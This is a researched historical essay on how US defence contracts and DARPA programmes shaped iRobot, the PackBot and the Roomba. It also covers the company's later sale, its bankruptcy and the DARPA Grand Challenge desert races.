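The dates are almost certainly wrong. In a press release of 17 November, iRobot (2008) announced six new Phase II awards from the Army, the Navy and DARPA, together worth $4.4 million. The government's award page, *iRobot Corp*, lists seven Phase II awards for 2008 and 2009, and any six of them add up to about $4.4 million. Somebody seems to have taken the number from the press release and assigned it to the wrong decade.

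The government's page gives a larger total of 19 Phase I and 11 Phase II awards, worth $10.29 million together, and dates the first to 2001. A $769,708 project with MIT to monitor the health of robot batteries appears twice with the same title and topic number, but the project's own page, *Nostra*, gives a single contract number. If the total counts both entries, the correct figures are 10 Phase II awards and about $9.5 million.

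Some awards from the 1990s are probably missing. Inknowvation's *iRobot Corporation*, a profile on a site that tracks the programme, also covers the company under its old name, IS Robotics, and dates the first award to 1996. Its amounts for single projects are $70,000 to $120,000 higher than the official ones. The difference is about the size of a Phase I award, so the site has probably added the two phases together.

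Even with the gaps, the awards cannot have been the company's main support in the years before the PackBot. More than half of the money on the official page dates from 2008 and 2009, when iRobot had already sold more than a thousand PackBots. Without the ten most recent entries, the total is less than $4.2 million. Even if iRobot had received all of that between 2001 and 2004, it would have been only about a tenth of its contract revenue in those years. Ordinary research contracts, including those from DARPA, mattered far more.

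### What DARPA wanted from a backpack robot

The contract that changed the company came out of a DARPA programme called Tactical Mobile Robotics, which began in June 1998 and aimed to give small units of soldiers on foot a robot that could go ahead of them in a city. Douglas Gage, an engineer at the Navy laboratory in San Diego, listed the requirements in *An evolutionary strategy for achieving autonomous navigation* (Gage, 1998). A soldier had to be able to carry the robot, so it could measure no more than about 60 by 50 by 20 centimetres and weigh no more than about 10 kilograms. The soldier also had to be able to set it up in bitter cold and complete darkness. The robot had to climb stairs, clamber over rubble and ideally open doors. It had to stay in contact with its operator among buildings, which interfere with radio. It also could not demand soldiers' attention during a fight or slow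 them down.

Most of these demands were harder to meet in a small robot than in a large one. A van can drive over a brick that a 20-centimetre-high robot has to climb. A small robot searching a hotel has to read room numbers placed at adult eye height. Ordinary computers and sensors would not fit inside one, and Gage expected the programme could afford to shrink only some of them. The programme also had to show working robots early, while the technology was still bulky, because it needed soldiers who would argue for keeping it going.

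DARPA planned four years of work in two phases. In the first, eight organisations developed parts of the technology, while three teams led by Draper Laboratory, Raytheon and the defence contractor SAIC designed complete systems in parallel. The eight included SRI, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, which had all built mobile robots with DARPA funding in the 1970s and 1980s. In the second phase, DARPA planned to build one or more of the designs and hold a final demonstration in mid-2002.

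IS Robotics, which was on neither list, came in through Urban Robot, a smaller DARPA programme that had called for proposals in 1997. DARPA merged the second phase of Urban Robot into Tactical Mobile Robotics in mid-1998, and several organisations from Urban Robot's first phase formed a team to give an early demonstration in the summer of 1999. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) led the team and wrote the overall software. IS Robotics supplied the vehicle, its simpler sensors and the reactions that depended on them. Carnegie Mellon worked on ways of driving the robot and on a panoramic camera, Oak Ridge National Laboratory on indoor maps and route planning, and the University of Southern California on the soldier's control unit. The team's robot became known as Urbie.

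iRobot later told a simpler version of the story. According to a statement by iRobot Corp about another DARPA award, the agency approached the company in 1998 to create the PackBot. That may well be how the conversation about the PackBot began. But IS Robotics had probably been working on Urban Robot for some months by then, after answering a public call, and the robot that DARPA asked for had to do much the same job.

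Gage's paper also contains some good evidence for the weak form of the claim about defence money, that it set the field's direction. He wanted ground robots that could drive to a point in a camera picture, retrace their route by sight and read street signs. Researchers had not yet produced anything he could use, and he thought this was because they did not find the problems attractive, not because of the difficulty. A programme manager with a budget can get people to work on a dull problem that the field would otherwise have left alone for years.

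### Steering with a picture

Gage assumed that robot vision would not improve much in the near future. He gave the example of a person following directions to a friend's house, who turns at the second or third light and looks for a green house with an elm tree in front. No robot of the time could do that. Full teleoperation would not solve the problem either, because a soldier who is driving a robot can't do much else. Gage wanted something between full autonomy and full teleoperation.

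In his method, visual servoing, the robot sends the operator a picture from its camera, and the operator marks a point in it, such as the corner of a doorway. The software stores the small patch of the image around that point. As the robot drives, the software looks for the same patch in each new picture and steers towards it, while other sensors keep the robot from hitting things. From time to time the operator receives a fresh picture with the target marked, and can choose again if the software has locked on to the wrong doorway.

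The command also needs rules for stopping. The operator or a default setting determines how close the robot must get to count as having arrived, and how good the match must be. The robot also needs a limit on how long or how far it may drive after losing sight of the target, and a time limit in case it goes round in circles.

The next step was to tell the robot what the target was. Gage listed twelve kinds of object that he thought software could recognise at least some of the time, including doors, dogs, bushes, vehicles and stairs. If the operator marks a vehicle and chooses the command to move under it, the robot checks that the marked area looks like a vehicle, drives there and hides beneath it. Its software should allow for losing the radio link and satellite position there. The robot can also listen for the engine, so that it leaves before the vehicle does.

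JPL's software combined commands like these with obstacle avoidance by voting. At any moment the robot can follow one of a fixed number of curved paths. Each behaviour gives every path a number of votes and can veto a path. Suppose the behaviour that seeks the target gives 10 votes to driving straight ahead, 6 to a slight right turn and 2 to a slight left turn. The obstacle software checks each path against a grid map built from range measurements, finds a wall straight ahead, vetoes that path and gives the other two 10 votes each. The right turn has 16 votes and the left has 12, so the robot turns right. If the operator takes over the steering, the obstacle software can still protect the robot. Unlike Shakey's planner, this one does not have to complete a plan before the robot moves.

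### The PackBot and its flippers

The PackBot drives on two tracks, like a tank. At the front it has a pair of flippers, short tracked arms that can turn through a full circle. To get over a kerb or a lump of concrete, the robot puts its flippers on top and drives forward, and their tracks help to pull the body up. If the robot lands on its back, it swings the flippers round to push itself upright.

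The flippers matter most on stairs. A robot on a staircase rests on the edges of the steps, and it is steady only while its centre of gravity lies between two edges that its tracks are touching. If each step is 18 centimetres high and 28 deep, the distance between edges along the slope is

√(18² + 28²) ≈ 33 centimetres

The centre of gravity can be almost 33 centimetres from the edge in front or the edge behind, so the tracks have to reach that far in both directions, about 67 centimetres in all. A robot built to DARPA's 60-centimetre limit would be slightly too short and would tip at every step. The flippers stretch out in front to lengthen the tracks and move the weight a little further forward, which is enough to make up the shortfall. They fold back beside the body to make the robot short enough to carry.

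Soldiers also handle their equipment roughly. The PackBot's computer had to survive a fall of more than ten feet (three metres) on to concrete, according to iRobot's annual report for 2007 (*Form 10-K*). Bomb disposal teams use charges to destroy what they find, so the company designed a firing circuit to prevent accidental explosions. It said operators needed only a few hours of training.

### Remote control in Afghanistan and Iraq

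The PackBots that soldiers received lacked the autonomy DARPA's researchers had been developing. In 2004 Pacis and colleagues at the Navy laboratory wrote that every robot the Defense Department had sent into a war zone was "strictly teleoperated". A soldier drove it by watching its camera picture, which is tiring even in good conditions because the camera sits so close to the ground. They also found the robots too heavy for long missions in rough country. They thought the robots were worth the trouble to troops only when the alternative was to risk somebody's life.

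The research continued at a Navy laboratory, which took over Tactical Mobile Robotics from DARPA at the end of September 2002, just as iRobot was bringing the PackBot to market. Its task was to test the best software from this and other DARPA programmes and pass it on to robots in use. In 2003 it installed the part of JPL's obstacle software that votes on paths on ROBART III, a laboratory robot whose development had started in 1992. Engineers in Idaho were using Brooks's layered control method, published in 1986, to keep a robot from hitting things while a person drove it. So the Pentagon was still paying for Brooks's ideas in its laboratories while his company sold it robots that soldiers drove by hand.

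By its 2007 annual report, iRobot was advertising software that let a PackBot drive between set points and avoid obstacles. In applications for small-business awards at about the same time, it described the small robots in the field as slow and said each needed its own operator. Both descriptions could be true if most users still drove their robots by remote control, which seems the most likely explanation.

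The company launched the PackBot on the military market in late 2002. *Roomba's Military Roots* describes PackBots searching the ruins of the World Trade Center after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If this is right, they must have been prototypes. Large orders came only with the wars and, by iRobot's own figures, grew quickly.

| Date | PackBots sold or delivered so far |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-2005 | more than 200 |
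| End of 2007 | more than 1,200 |
| November 2008 | more than 2,000 |

Most of the robots sold by mid-2005 had gone to Afghanistan and Iraq. The number sold nearly doubled in 2004, which the company attributed to the level of fighting there and the many explosive devices soldiers faced. Sales in the first half of 2005 were more than triple those in the same months of 2004, and iRobot delivered part of a Navy order for 152 robots. Larger numbers made each robot cheaper to build. The cost per PackBot fell by about 12 per cent in 2004 and was 25 per cent lower in the first half of 2005 than a year earlier.

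DARPA had paid for a scout that would enter buildings ahead of a patrol, but the PackBot sold in large numbers because of roadside bombs. Its weakness, a lack of autonomy, mattered least in bomb disposal. The climbing ability that DARPA had insisted on, which came from IS Robotics' part of the project, was still useful.

### The Army's next robot

In the defence authorisation law for 2001, Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should operate without crews by 2015, which gave the industry a further reason to expect military sales. The Army was also planning a family of new vehicles and robots under the name Future Combat Systems, and iRobot won the job of developing its small reconnaissance robot, the Small Unmanned Ground Vehicle.

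This contract was different from those of the 1990s. iRobot was a subcontractor and worked on the robot with Boeing. The Army repaid iRobot's costs, so revenue depended on how many engineers the company assigned to the work. In 2004 the programme brought in 35.9 per cent of iRobot's contract revenue, or about $4.4 million. Without it, contract revenue that year would have been about $7.9 million, hardly more than the total for 2003. The company warned investors that only a few major government programmes paid for military robots, and that losing a place in one of them would hurt its business. Even if iRobot did all the development work, the Army could buy the finished robot from another company.

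### How much of the revenue was military

Contracts accounted for 82 per cent of iRobot's revenue in 2000 and 89 per cent in 2001, the figures that make it look most like a defence laboratory. These shares overstate its dependence on the United States government, because contract revenue includes money from foreign governments and industrial customers, but they also leave out any robots that the government bought as products.

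The prospectus gives exact federal shares only from 2004. In that year federal agencies provided 78.1 per cent of contract revenue and 86.3 per cent of military product sales. All federal money made up 20.1 per cent of the company's revenue, or about $19.1 million, while Roomba sales made up 73.8 per cent.

There are two ways to estimate the federal share of revenue in 2000 and 2001. If federal agencies paid for the same proportion of contract work in those years as in 2004, their share of all revenue was about 64 per cent in 2000 and 70 per cent in 2001. The other method uses Pentagon records. *iRobot Corporation*, a page on a site that collects defence contracts, lists $3.5 million for 2000, $5.9 million for 2001 and $11.6 million for 2004. These figures are too low because they leave out work such as the Army robot, for which iRobot was a subcontractor. The 2004 figure is about 61 per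 cent of the federal revenue in the prospectus. If the site missed the same proportion in the earlier years, the federal share was about 54 per cent in 2000 and 72 per cent in 2001.

Both methods use proportions from a single later year, and the second compares contracts signed with revenue that may be earned in a different year, but their results agree fairly well. Federal money, nearly all of it military, probably provided somewhat more than half of iRobot's revenue in 2000 and about 70 per cent in 2001. The company depended heavily on this money, though less than the contract share suggests, and its dependence fell very quickly after the Roomba went on sale.

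Military income kept growing while the federal share of revenue fell. Contract revenue was higher in 2004 than in 2001, and by then iRobot was also selling the PackBot. In the first half of 2005 the federal share rose back to 47.6 per cent. Part of the rise was seasonal, because shops order vacuum cleaners for Christmas and the company has earned as much as 73 per cent of a year's consumer revenue in the second half. But the Navy's order and the Army's programme had also made the government business much larger.

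iRobot looks more dependent on government work when measured by research staff than by revenue. In July 2005 it had 68 research and development staff on projects paid for by outside customers, chiefly the government, and 40 on its own consumer products, although the consumer business brought in most of the money over a full year.

Shareholders may sue a company that leaves a risk out of its prospectus, so the company has a reason to stress how much it depends on any one customer. But the percentages come from its accounts, which are audited for full years, so they are more reliable than anything the founders have said in interviews about what kept the company going.

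### What the government could do with iRobot's inventions

Under some of its contracts, iRobot kept the patents on its inventions, but the government could use them or have other firms use them on its behalf. If iRobot had patented a new kind of track under such a contract, the Army could have hired a competitor to build robots with that track for its own use, but this permission would not have let the competitor sell them to the public. The prospectus lists two likely consequences. The government could set up a second supplier, or it could get a lower price from iRobot by raising that possibility in negotiations.

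Some contracts let the government give technical data, such as drawings, test results and software instructions, to outsiders without any limit on their use. A rival that received the data could use them in commercial products, as long as it did not infringe a patent. iRobot told investors that this could help other companies compete with it in civilian markets. Data from SBIR awards had better protection, but only for a limited period.

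The government had other powers that an ordinary customer would lack. It could end a contract at any time and for any reason, audit the company's costs and demand money back, or require iRobot to fill military orders before more profitable ones. iRobot also needed a licence for every export of PackBots. It had the PackBot made in the United States, while a Chinese manufacturer built the Roomba.

None of these rights applied to work that the company paid for itself. In 2003 and 2004 it spent most of its own research money on improving the Roomba.

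## What the Roomba owed to military work, and why iRobot left defence

iRobot launched the PackBot and the Roomba within months of each other, and many accounts treat the vacuum cleaner as a descendant of the military robot. *Roomba's Military Roots* has the fullest version. It traces the Roomba's navigation software to programs that guided PackBots through caves and rubble, its stair sensors to military sensors that kept robots off ledges, and its toughness to the Pentagon's durability requirements. iRobot's own people tell it differently. In most of their accounts the military contribution is research on clearing minefields, and toys and floor-cleaning machines matter at least as much.

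### A robot that did not know where it was

The idea for the Roomba is older than iRobot. Joe Jones, a researcher at MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, began building a robot cleaner as a side project in 1988, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Roomba Inventor Joe Jones on His New Weed-Killing Robot*. In *Don't Fear the Robot*, Jones dates the resulting machine, the Rug Warrior, to 1989. It had bump sensors and a sweeper made from a bottle brush. It picked up test dirt at a demonstration but was too fragile to clean his apartment. No iRobot defence contract can have shaped it, because iRobot did not exist until 1990. The laboratory, however, owed its early computers largely to DARPA.

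Jones joined the company in 1992. In the summer of 1999 he and a colleague, Paul Sandin, proposed a cheap floor cleaner they called DustPuppy, and management gave them $10,000 and two weeks to build a prototype. They used behaviour-based control, the method of layered simple reactions that Rodney Brooks had worked out at MIT. Jones explains the core of the program with two behaviours, Cruise and Escape.

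Cruise ignores every sensor and always sends a command to drive forward. Escape reads two switches behind the front bumper and sends a command only when at least one has closed. A short piece of code called an arbiter passes one command to the motors, choosing Escape's if both behaviours send one.

| Bumper switches closed | Command from Cruise | Command from Escape | What the robot does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
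| Neither | forward | none | drives forward |
| Left | forward | spin right | spins right |
| Right | forward | spin left | spins left |
| Both | forward | spin, direction chosen arbitrarily | spins |

If the left side of the robot hits a chair leg, the left switch closes, Escape overrides Cruise, and the robot turns right in place until the switch opens. Escape then stops, and Cruise drives the robot off on its new heading. The body is round and the wheels sit on its diameter, so the robot can always turn in place without catching on anything.

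This program does not record where the robot has been. People often told Jones to make the robot remember where it had been and drive in parallel rows, but a robot that measures its position only by its wheels soon loses track. Around 2000, a sensor system that could fix this would have added more than $1,000 to the cost.

Random driving does cover a floor if it goes on long enough. In an idealised room where the robot is equally likely to be anywhere, the share of floor it has missed is about

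e^(–k)

where k is the total area the brush has swept divided by the area of the room. After sweeping an area equal to the whole room, the robot has still missed about 37 per cent of it. After three times the area it has missed 5 per cent, and after five times less than 1 per cent. Real rooms are harder because corners get fewer visits. VentureBeat, in an interview with iRobot's executives, reported that early Roombas took several times longer than a person to clean a room. The delay hardly matters in an empty house, and a missed patch of dust will probably go the next day. A minefield with 5 per cent of its mines left in it is still a minefield.

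### The spiral from the minefield

The first Roomba had more behaviours than these two. Garfinkel described watching it work in *iRobot Roomba*, a review for *Technology Review* in the autumn of 2002. The owner pressed a button for a small, medium or large room, and the robot swept in a widening spiral. When it hit something, it backed up and set off in a new direction. Sometimes it followed a wall, or drove straight until it hit something. Garfinkel wrote that iRobot had first developed the spiral for a robot designed to clear minefields.

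Colin Angle, iRobot's chief executive until 2024, has made similar claims ever since. In *Leave No Stone Unturned, Ideas for Innovations Are Everywhere*, an article for a NASA magazine, he wrote that the home division had used mine-hunting algorithms from the government division. In a 2018 interview with The Verge, he described the military work as a way for a robot to be sure it had covered an area. In *Roomba* (2026), an interview on the podcast Version History, he spoke of search algorithms developed with DARPA, which the first Roomba used to make sure it cleaned the room.

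These accounts probably all come from one source, Angle. Garfinkel had interviewed him for his review, and the later versions are Angle's own. The review is the best account because it dates from the launch and makes a narrow claim about one movement pattern. The strongest later version can't be right as it stands, because Garfinkel noted that the robot's path did not guarantee full coverage, and Angle agreed with this on another podcast, *How I Built This*. According to the transcript in StationLM's *iRobot* (2026), he added that nobody would die if it missed a spot.

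Jones's account does not contradict the narrow claim, because he presents Cruise and Escape as the minimum and writes that cleaning efficiently takes more behaviours. According to *Hitting the Books* (Liu, 2022), the patent by Jones and his colleague Mark Chiappetta combines a deterministic component with random motion, and the finished robot needed dozens of programmed behaviours. The spiral could easily be one of them. A robot with only Cruise and Escape would clean a room slowly, and a spiral speeds up the work on open floor, though a robot with only a spiral would get stuck at the first chair leg.

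A civilian team could well have found the spiral too. To drive one, the robot only has to turn a little less sharply on each circuit, and it needs no map or position sensor. Engineers who had ruled out parallel rows had few other patterns to choose from. The minefield work probably saved the Roomba team some time and may have given them confidence in the method, but the product is unlikely to have depended on it.

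The claim about PackBot navigation is much weaker. In 2004 Pacis and colleagues wrote that every robot the Pentagon had sent into a war zone was teleoperated, so the PackBots in Afghan caves had no navigation software to pass on to the Roomba. Some soldiers did not want autonomy. *Challenges for deploying man-portable robots into hostile environments* reports that the Army asked engineers to leave all autonomous functions out of another small robot, built for tunnels and sewers. The research software for the PackBot's forerunner was more capable, but it planned the robot's path on a map built from range measurements, and the Roomba's sensors could not produce such a map.

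The dates don't fit either. Angle recalled that iRobot began pressing Washington to send PackBots to Afghanistan after seeing news reports of soldiers entering caves with a pistol and a rope round the waist. That was after September 2001. By then Jones's team had been working on the Roomba for two years.

The popular story seems to have merged two kinds of military robot. Clearing munitions was one of the few jobs for which the Navy wanted small robots to work without a driver. *Development of a simple autonomous system of small robots to clear unexploded submunition ordnance* (DeBolt, Aviles and colleagues, 2000) reported that after several years the Navy was building demonstration systems for fairly easy terrain. If the Roomba's software has a military relative, it is a little-known research robot of this kind, not the PackBot.

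Little evidence supports the other two claims. Garfinkel described in detail how the Roomba avoided falling down stairs. Infrared sensors on the edge detected a drop, a change in motor current showed that a wheel had gone over, and ten anti-skid plates gripped the floor if both failed. He did not link any of this to military work, although he credited other parts of the robot to earlier iRobot projects.

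iRobot did not carry its military durability standards over to the Roomba. It built the first model to last 150 hours, a European standard for upright vacuum cleaners. An upright that runs for half an hour a week takes almost six years to reach that figure, but many owners ran their Roombas for an hour a day and reached it in five months. The robots broke, the company replaced them free of charge, and by Angle's account it took two years to solve the problem.

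### What the contracts paid for

The strongest argument that the Roomba owed something to military work is financial. Angle said the company went six and a half years before it began a month with enough money in the bank to pay its staff. It took no venture capital until its eighth year. In the meantime it sold wheeled, tracked and legged robots to researchers at firms such as Mitsubishi for $5,000 to $10,000 each, and asked for half the price in advance so it could buy the parts.

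iRobot also offered large companies an unusual deal. In iRobot's 2020 essay *Build A Rover, Send It To The Moon, Sell The Movie Rights*, Angle explained that a partner that covered iRobot's costs could cancel a project at any time. iRobot took no profit up front but would share in the earnings if a product reached the market. He counted 14 business models, including toys, museum exhibits and robots for oil wells, that the company tried before one lasted. Few led to a product, but the partners had paid the engineers' wages.

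Government contracts did the same on a larger scale. Angle told VentureBeat that DARPA first paid the company $120,000 to write a proposal for a stair-climbing robot and then awarded it $4 million, which he called a turning point. The $4 million award equalled a third of iRobot's contract revenue for 2001, though the work probably lasted more than a year. In 2000 and 2001, while the team developed the Roomba, more than half of iRobot's revenue probably came from the federal government.

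The contracts did not pay for the Roomba itself, however. *Roomba's Military Roots* quotes Angle as saying that the military business was "quite profitable" and helped the company learn to make vacuum cleaners. This may be true of the years when the Army was buying PackBots by the hundred, but not of 2000 to 2002, when investors were covering the company's losses. The money to develop the Roomba therefore came at least partly from investors.

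When Angle accepted an award from the SBIR programme in 2011, he also said that iRobot could not have become the industry's leader without the programme. Its grants were a small part of the company's income before the Roomba, however. His point holds up better for defence contracts in general, which kept a group of robot engineers employed for a decade when banks and shops had no use for them. Without that work, Joe Jones might still have experimented with a bottle brush, but he might not have had a company to give him two weeks and a budget.

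### Toys, brushes and Cheerios

The Roomba had to sell for $199. PackBots cost $45,000 to $50,000 each even after the price had come down, so knowing only how to build military robots would have been little help in making a Roomba.

iRobot learned to build cheaply from Hasbro, the toy company. Under a contract of about three years it developed My Real Baby, a doll that responded to being rocked or fed, and sold about 150,000 of them. Angle had been used to machined aluminium and connectors at $75 each. When he asked Hasbro for its catalogue of gears, the staff told him they had none, because they moulded whatever gear a toy needed. They also told him he could estimate the cost of a toy by weighing it. The moulds are expensive but the cost is spread over so many copies that it nearly disappears, leaving the price of the plastic. Motors cost 50 cents to a dollar. iRobot made little or no profit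 on the doll, but it came away with the manufacturing methods that a $199 robot required.

*Roomba's Military Roots* reports that Angle credited iRobot's military business with teaching the company to manufacture. In his essay and both of his 2026 interviews, he credits the toys instead. The later account is more convincing, because large orders for the PackBot came only after the Roomba was on sale.

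According to Angle, iRobot's knowledge of cleaning came from SC Johnson, the maker of floor wax. In the mid-1990s the two companies worked on an autonomous floor cleaner for places such as supermarkets and airports. SC Johnson hoped to sell special chemicals for it, but the machine never went on sale. Garfinkel traced many of the Roomba's brush and vacuum ideas to this project, though he named the partner as Johnson Controls, a different company, almost certainly by mistake.

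Jones gives more credit to Melville Bissell, who patented a carpet sweeper in 1876. A household vacuum cleaner draws about 1,400 watts, which would empty a Roomba-sized battery in about a minute. A sweeper needs far less power because a turning brush lifts the dirt. The team built a working robot sweeper, but when a focus group learned that it had no vacuum, the price they were willing to pay fell by half. Jones could spare only three watts for a vacuum, so he narrowed the air inlet until the small amount of air moved as fast as in an ordinary vacuum cleaner. He built the first version from an old heat gun, cardboard and packing tape.

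About two weeks before the company had to order its moulds, a prototype drove over some test dirt and left it on the floor. Jones scattered crushed Cheerios on a glass table and watched the brush from underneath. He saw that the bristles flicked dirt into a cloud, and much of it bounced back out, instead of carrying it round to the bin as he had assumed. He extended the cover behind the brush so that escaping dirt got a second pass, and the robot cleaned again. The team did not yet understand how its own brush worked, so it had evidently not inherited a finished cleaning system from the SC Johnson project.

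### The Trilobite

The Swedish appliance maker Electrolux was selling a robot vacuum, the Trilobite, in 2001, a year before the Roomba, according to *The history of the Roomba* (Kerr and Krasnove, 2013). Electrolux started from vacuum cleaners rather than robots, so robot vacuums would have existed without iRobot's defence work.

But the Trilobite cost about $2,000, ten times as much as the Roomba, and never reached a mass market. Angle had tested such prices informally for years. When strangers learned what he did, they would ask when he was going to clean their floors, and he would ask if they would pay $5,000. They said that for that money they would hire a cleaner.

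iRobot sold 70,000 Roombas in the first three months. The next year nearly went wrong. After the Thanksgiving sales of 2003 the company had sold only 50,000 more and had 250,000 in stock. Then Pepsi, without telling iRobot, ran a television advertisement in which a robot vacuum chases the comedian Dave Chappelle, and the stock sold in six weeks. Kerr and Krasnove date the Roomba's first serious competitors to 2010.

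So iRobot probably brought the cheap robot vacuum forward by some years. Defence money contributed, mostly by keeping the company alive. The low price owes more to Hasbro and to Jones's decision to do without position sensing. His control method came from a laboratory that DARPA had long supported, but the military had not directly asked for it.

### The sale of the defence business

In February 2016 iRobot agreed to sell its defence and security unit, including the PackBot, to Arlington Capital Partners, a private equity firm, for $45 million. Angle said the sale would allow "full focus on the home".

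The sale price was low for a business of that kind. iRobot delivered about 800 PackBots between the end of 2007 and November 2008. Even at $45,000 each, the lowest price Angle remembers, they would have brought in $36 million in eleven months. Eight years later the whole unit, including its designs and customers, sold for little more than that. The most likely reason is that the wars that had created the demand were largely over for American troops, who left Iraq in 2011 and ended their combat mission in Afghanistan in 2014. Meanwhile, the home business had grown large. The company's revenue was already above $400 million in 2012, and by about the time of the sale it had sold some 10 million Roombas.

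iRobot left defence because it had found a better business. It had warned its first shareholders in 2005 how much its military side depended on a few programmes. Nobody at the company seems to have given a moral reason for leaving. Angle still speaks with pride of the postcards from soldiers saying the robots had saved lives, and he estimates that bombs and other hazards destroyed 500 to 1,000 of the machines.

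Arlington renamed the unit Endeavor Robotics. FLIR, known for its thermal cameras, bought Endeavor in 2019 and later became part of Teledyne, another American technology company with defence customers. Armed forces around the world still use the PackBot and related robots, mainly to inspect and destroy bombs. One of these, the FirstLook, weighs 2.4 kilograms and can turn itself over after a fall. Soldiers send it into buildings and caves to look round, or use it to carry an explosive charge up to a roadside bomb. The PackBot also has civilian uses, and went into the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant after the 2011 tsunami.

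### Amazon, bankruptcy and Picea

Without the defence unit, iRobot depended almost entirely on floor cleaning. It tried lawnmowers and mopping robots, but neither matched the Roomba's success. Its revenue peaked in 2021 at more than $1.5 billion. By then American tariffs and the pandemic had raised its costs, and Angle remembers paying $22 for a resistor that normally cost half a cent. Chinese manufacturers were also selling robots that customers liked.

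The Roomba had also lost its original advantage. Once position sensing became cheap, a robot that wandered at random looked slow beside one that drove in rows. iRobot added a camera and mapping software in 2015, but VentureBeat noted that it was not the first company to do so.

Amazon offered $1.7 billion for iRobot in August 2022. Britain's competition authority cleared the deal, but the European Commission opened a formal investigation, worried that Amazon would favour the Roomba over rival products in its own shop. Amazon cut its offer to $1.42 billion in July 2023 after iRobot borrowed $200 million to keep operating. In January 2024 the two companies abandoned the deal, before the US Federal Trade Commission had reached a decision. Amazon paid iRobot a $94 million fee, iRobot laid off 31 per cent of its staff, and Angle resigned.

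By March 2025 iRobot had sold 50 million Roombas but might have to close, Ivanova (2025) reported in *Roomba creator iRobot was once courted by Amazon for a vacuum revolution*. On 14 December it filed for bankruptcy under a plan that gave ownership to Shenzhen Picea Robotics, the Chinese company that already made its vacuum cleaners. iRobot's shares left the stock exchange, and Picea now owns the Roomba brand and its technology.

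Angle has given two explanations for the collapse. Just after the filing, in an interview for Rogelberg's *'It's a cage match'* (2025), he named competition from China, where he said the market favoured domestic products. In April 2026, on *How I Built This*, he put more of the blame on the regulators, who he believed had known that blocking Amazon would push iRobot into somebody else's hands. Both explanations spare his own decisions, though he led the company until the deal failed. The first fits the order of events better, because iRobot was already losing ground and needed a rescue when Amazon made the offer that regulators went on to block.

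iRobot's sale of its defence business in 2016 probably made the later sale of the company itself easier. A Chinese manufacturer trying to buy the maker of the American army's bomb disposal robots would have faced a national-security review in Washington, with little chance of passing.

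## DARPA's robot contests and the driverless car

While iRobot was selling soldiers a remote-controlled robot, DARPA was looking for full-sized vehicles that needed no driver. Congress's goal that a third of ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015 was less demanding. It referred to "unmanned remotely controlled technology", so a truck driven from miles away would have counted. In 2003 DARPA opened the Grand Challenge, a contest for vehicles that could cross a desert without human control, and offered the winner $1 million.

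### Why DARPA offered a prize

Congress had also allowed DARPA to award up to $10 million a year in cash prizes for the results of research with a possible military use, under a law reprinted in a DARPA (2006) report to Congress. Any contest that paid more than $1 million needed a senior Pentagon official's approval, and the permission was due to lapse in 2007. Colonel Negron, who managed the first contest, told AFCEA he thought no other government agency could offer cash prizes.

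DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) explained why the agency chose autonomous ground vehicles as its subject. Only a few groups worked on them. These groups sought a fundamental understanding of difficult terrain, and their methods took so much computing that the vehicles moved very slowly. The researchers expected faster computers to solve that problem eventually, but the armed forces wanted an average of at least 15 to 20 miles (24 to 32 kilometres) an hour over a useful distance.

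So DARPA set an easier problem and demanded speed. It would give each vehicle a dense list of satellite positions to follow, so the vehicle did not have to work out a route. It only had to stay on a rough road, avoid obstacles and keep moving. This is good evidence for the weak form of the claim about defence money, because DARPA said openly that it was steering researchers from one problem to another.

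DARPA also wanted entrants who had never worked for the Pentagon. It barred government organisations from entering and teams from spending federal money on their vehicles. Its *Rules* for the first race offered a single prize and promised no government contract afterwards.

### The race nobody finished

DARPA received 106 applications for the 2004 race. It invited 25 teams to a qualifying event at a California speedway, where 21 came and 15 qualified. On 13 March the vehicles set out from Barstow, California, for Primm, Nevada, 142 miles (229 kilometres) away. A vehicle had to average just over 14 miles an hour to finish within the ten-hour limit.

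Two teams withdrew before the start, and four vehicles failed in or near the starting area, including a high school's entry, which hit a wall. Nine others reached the course, and six of them covered more than a mile.

| Team | Distance | What stopped the vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red Team (Carnegie Mellon) | 7.4 miles | left a mountain bend and stuck on a bank of earth |
| SciAutonics II | 6.7 miles | drove into an embankment |
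| Digital Auto Drive | 6.0 miles | could not get past a football-sized rock after a pause |
| Golem Group | 5.2 miles | did not apply enough throttle to climb a hill |
| Team Caltech | 1.3 miles | went through a fence and could not get back through it |
| TerraMax | 1.2 miles | kept backing away from roadside bushes |

Some of these faults would have occurred even with better vision. The Golem Group's truck stopped on the road, in gear and with its engine running, because its software did not press the accelerator hard enough. Other vehicles got into ordinary trouble and could not get out of it. A human driver would have dealt with most of these situations in seconds.

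DARPA kept its $1 million and called the event a success because of the publicity and the number of newcomers. It had a motive to say so, since it was asking Congress to support another race, but the next race supported its claim. The agency doubled the prize and set the date for 8 October 2005.

### Stanley wins in 2005

This time 195 teams applied, 160 of them for the first time. DARPA staff watched 136 videos, visited 118 teams and tested 43 vehicles at the speedway before choosing 23 for the race. The course was a 132-mile (212-kilometre) loop that started and finished at Primm. Two hours before the start, DARPA gave the teams a file listing 2,935 positions, on average 72 metres apart, with the width of the permitted corridor and the speed limit at each. Beer Bottle Pass, near the end of the course, was a steep, narrow descent with a sheer drop on one side.

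Five of the 23 vehicles completed the course, and DARPA reported that 22 went further than the best vehicle of the year before.

| Place | Team | Average speed, miles an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Stanford Racing | 19.1 |
| 2 | Red Team (Carnegie Mellon) | 18.6 |
| 3 | Red Team Too (Carnegie Mellon) | 18.2 |
| 4 | Gray Team | 17.5 |
| 5 | TerraMax | 10.2 |

Stanford's entry, a Volkswagen Touareg named Stanley, finished in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 58 seconds, as Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) reported in *Stanley*. DARPA printed the time as 6 hours, 53 minutes and 8 seconds, probably by dropping a digit. The second vehicle was about 11 minutes slower. TerraMax, a huge truck from the military truck maker Oshkosh, was still going at sunset, so officials paused it in the desert overnight. It finished the next morning after almost 13 hours of driving, too late to qualify for the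 prize.

DARPA had told the teams that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could manage the route, so Stanley's team at Stanford bought a good car and concentrated on software and testing. The team had a complete working system almost a year before the race. In December 2004 a person had to step in about once a mile, and by July 2005 about once every 20 miles. Over the last 418 miles before the qualifying event, nobody had to step in.

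### Who paid for the race

DARPA spent about $7.8 million organising the 2005 contest, plus the $2 million prize. The total was less than iRobot had earned from research contracts the year before. In return, the agency got the work of more than 1,000 people in the 43 semi-finalist teams.

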